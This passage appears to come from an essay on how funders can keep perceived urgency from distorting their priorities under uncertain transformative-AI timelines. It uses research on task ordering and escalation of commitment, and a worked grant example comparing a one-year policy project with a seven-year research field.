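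The estimated benefit of a grant would have to be a range, with a separate estimate of the chance that the work finishes in time. It would help to estimate the benefit before looking at the deadline, so that the deadline can't influence the estimate. The main danger is that a large made-up number will dominate the comparison. The founder of a research field can claim that the field will be worth a thousand times as much as a policy briefing, and nobody can prove otherwise.

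The case for deciding the order of tasks in advance also rests mostly on inference. Planning ahead helped Wu's players by correcting an excessive attraction to points. It might correct an excessive attraction to deadlines too, since a planner can see what each urgent task would displace, but her experiments didn't show this.

Evidence from radiology somewhat supports following a set order. *Discretionary Task Ordering* analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who could depart from the order of their queues. The radiologists tended to pick cases they expected to finish quickly or that resembled one another. Because cases entered the queues at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of these departures. They found that departing from the order made radiologists less productive, especially when they chose the quickest cases first.

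The doctors lost productivity partly because they spent time choosing cases. Grouping similar cases improved productivity when it happened without the doctors' intervention, but reduced it when they did it themselves. A grantmaker who reconsiders priorities every morning may lose time in the same way. But the study measured productivity, so we can't conclude from it whether a set order helps people choose more valuable work.

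Zhu and other researchers recommend setting aside time for important work, according to the Press Herald. Zhu's own experience suggests that intending to do so is not enough. She had promised herself to put the most important things first after her third child was born, but she gave the interview while holding the baby because a reporter had emailed. A foundation short of staff time could reserve two days a week for slow proposals. It would also need a rule for emergencies, such as allowing an interruption only if waiting until the next unreserved day would destroy much of the value of responding.

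### Closing conditions and review dates

A claim that time is short can keep people from other work long after the reason for it has gone. To prevent this, people could say what will end the urgency and set a review date when they first make the claim. For example, a campaigner might write that the chance to amend a bill ends with the vote in June, and that the team will return to its training programme in July whatever the result.

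This goes further than any published proposal for AI safety, though untanglerfish's request that 80,000 Hours set a threshold for broadening its focus comes close. The best support comes from research on why people persist with failing projects. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making decision-makers more responsive to evidence. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets and change policy if they were missed.

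Later research on new products, however, found that managers gained little from committing to a stopping rule they had chosen themselves, and that they distorted information to make a product look more successful than it was. It may therefore be safer for somebody outside the project to set the condition for stopping and decide whether the project has met it.

Simonson and Staw also found that people responded better to evidence when others judged how they made a decision instead of its result. This could reduce the fear of regret that Ord describes. A grantmaker would have less reason to avoid a good but slow project if their employer judged the reasoning behind the grant and did not punish them for bad luck.

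Reviewing plans too often can do harm. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong project, and that a project which depends on every small change is probably too fragile to be worth doing. Its author also reports seeing people make bad updates. A yearly review, with an exception for large surprises, would limit how often someone might be tempted to abandon a good project because of a new forecast.

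### A funder's choice

Suppose a foundation can make one grant in January 2027. A policy project would advise a legislature and have its effect within a year, while a new research field would take seven years. The foundation thinks that, if AI doesn't arrive first, the policy project has a 50 per cent chance of achieving 10 units of value and the field has a 10 per cent chance of achieving 150. Their expected values are 5 and 15 units, before any discount for the chance that AI arrives first.

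The foundation gives a 90 per cent chance that AI will arrive after January 2028 and a 50 per cent chance that it will arrive after January 2034. Averaging Ord's forecast with Kokotajlo's from March 2026 would give roughly these figures. The policy project is then worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 units and the field 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 units.

The grants committee still prefers the policy project because it thinks there isn't enough time for the field. The implied-probability test checks that reason against the foundation's own forecast, which puts the chance of AI arriving after January 2034 at 50 per cent. The field is worth three times as much as the policy project before the discount, so time alone would justify rejecting it only if that chance were below 0.9 ÷ 3, or 30 per cent.

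Leverage might give the committee another reason. The policy project might do more good if AI arrived between 2028 and 2034, because there would be few other safeguards. The foundation puts the chance of AI arriving in that period at 40 per cent. If the project did three times as much good in that case, it would be worth 5 × (0.4 × 3 + 0.5) = 8.5 units, more than the field. It would equal the field if it did 2.5 times as much good.

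The table shows how this and two other changes would affect the decision.

| Assumption | Policy project | Research field | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.5 | 7.5 | Field |
| Policy project does three times as much good if AI arrives in 2028–2034 | 8.5 | 7.5 | Policy project |
| Another funder backs a similar field, so this one adds only 8 units before the discount | 4.5 | 4.0 | Policy project |
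| The chance of AI arriving later is 50% for January 2028 and 10% for January 2034 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Policy project |

The foundation should also ask whether it has to choose. If the field's founders can wait a year, it can pay for the policy project now and the field in January 2028. The delay lowers the field's chance of finishing in time to about 46 per cent and its expected value to 6.9 units, so the two grants are worth 11.4 units together. Starting with the policy project is the better plan if there is more than about a 43 per cent chance that the founders and the money will still be available.

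Suppose they can't wait, and the foundation chooses the field. It sets a review for January 2029, when it will have spent two sevenths of the grant. The remaining money could buy policy work worth about 3.2 units, if similar opportunities exist then. Finishing the field would be worth 15 units multiplied by the chance that the field is ready in time. The foundation should therefore continue unless that chance has fallen below about 21 per cent.

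The field would do better on this test if two years passed without transformative AI. The averaged forecast gave an 81 per cent chance of reaching January 2029 without it. If that happens and nothing else changes, the chance of finishing in time rises from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent, because the foundation can rule out the earliest arrival dates.

Lack of progress could still justify stopping. If the field had attracted so few researchers that its chance of success had dropped to 2 per cent, finishing it would be worth at most 3 units, even if it were certain to finish in time. Before making the grant, the foundation should decide what evidence would lower its estimate that far, such as the founders recruiting no one from outside their own university.

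### Too much correction

A fixed share for slow work would be wasteful if transformative AI were very near. Suppose a foundation reserves $30 million of its $100 million budget for slow projects, which would do three times as much good per dollar as its fast ones if they finished in time. If the slow projects have a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time, the reserved money does as much good as $45 million of fast grants. If the chance is only 10 per cent, it does as much good as $9 million, and the foundation loses the equivalent of $21 million. The foundation could avoid some of this loss by lowering the share as its forecast for transformative AI moved earlier.

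Telling everyone to give deadlines less weight would also be a poor remedy. It would help people who rush to meet deadlines that don't matter, but it would harm those who already give real ones too little weight, as Wu's players did. A good check must be able to show that hurrying is justified, as the funder's calculation does when AI is likely to arrive soon.

People may also use a check as an excuse to delay acting. In the Forethought essay, Ord warns against waiting for the uncertainty about AI timelines to disappear, because it probably won't until transformative AI is almost here. He thinks only the crudest responses will still be possible by then.

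He insists that "none of this implies we can slack off", comparing the work to a race in which time matters whether it turns out to be a sprint or a marathon. For example, starting the foundation's research field a year late would reduce its expected value by about 8 per cent, even though the field has seven years of work ahead and no legislature is about to vote on it.

A foundation that wants six more months to compare projects should say what it expects to learn in that time and how this could change its choice. If no likely finding would change its choice, the foundation should make the grant now.
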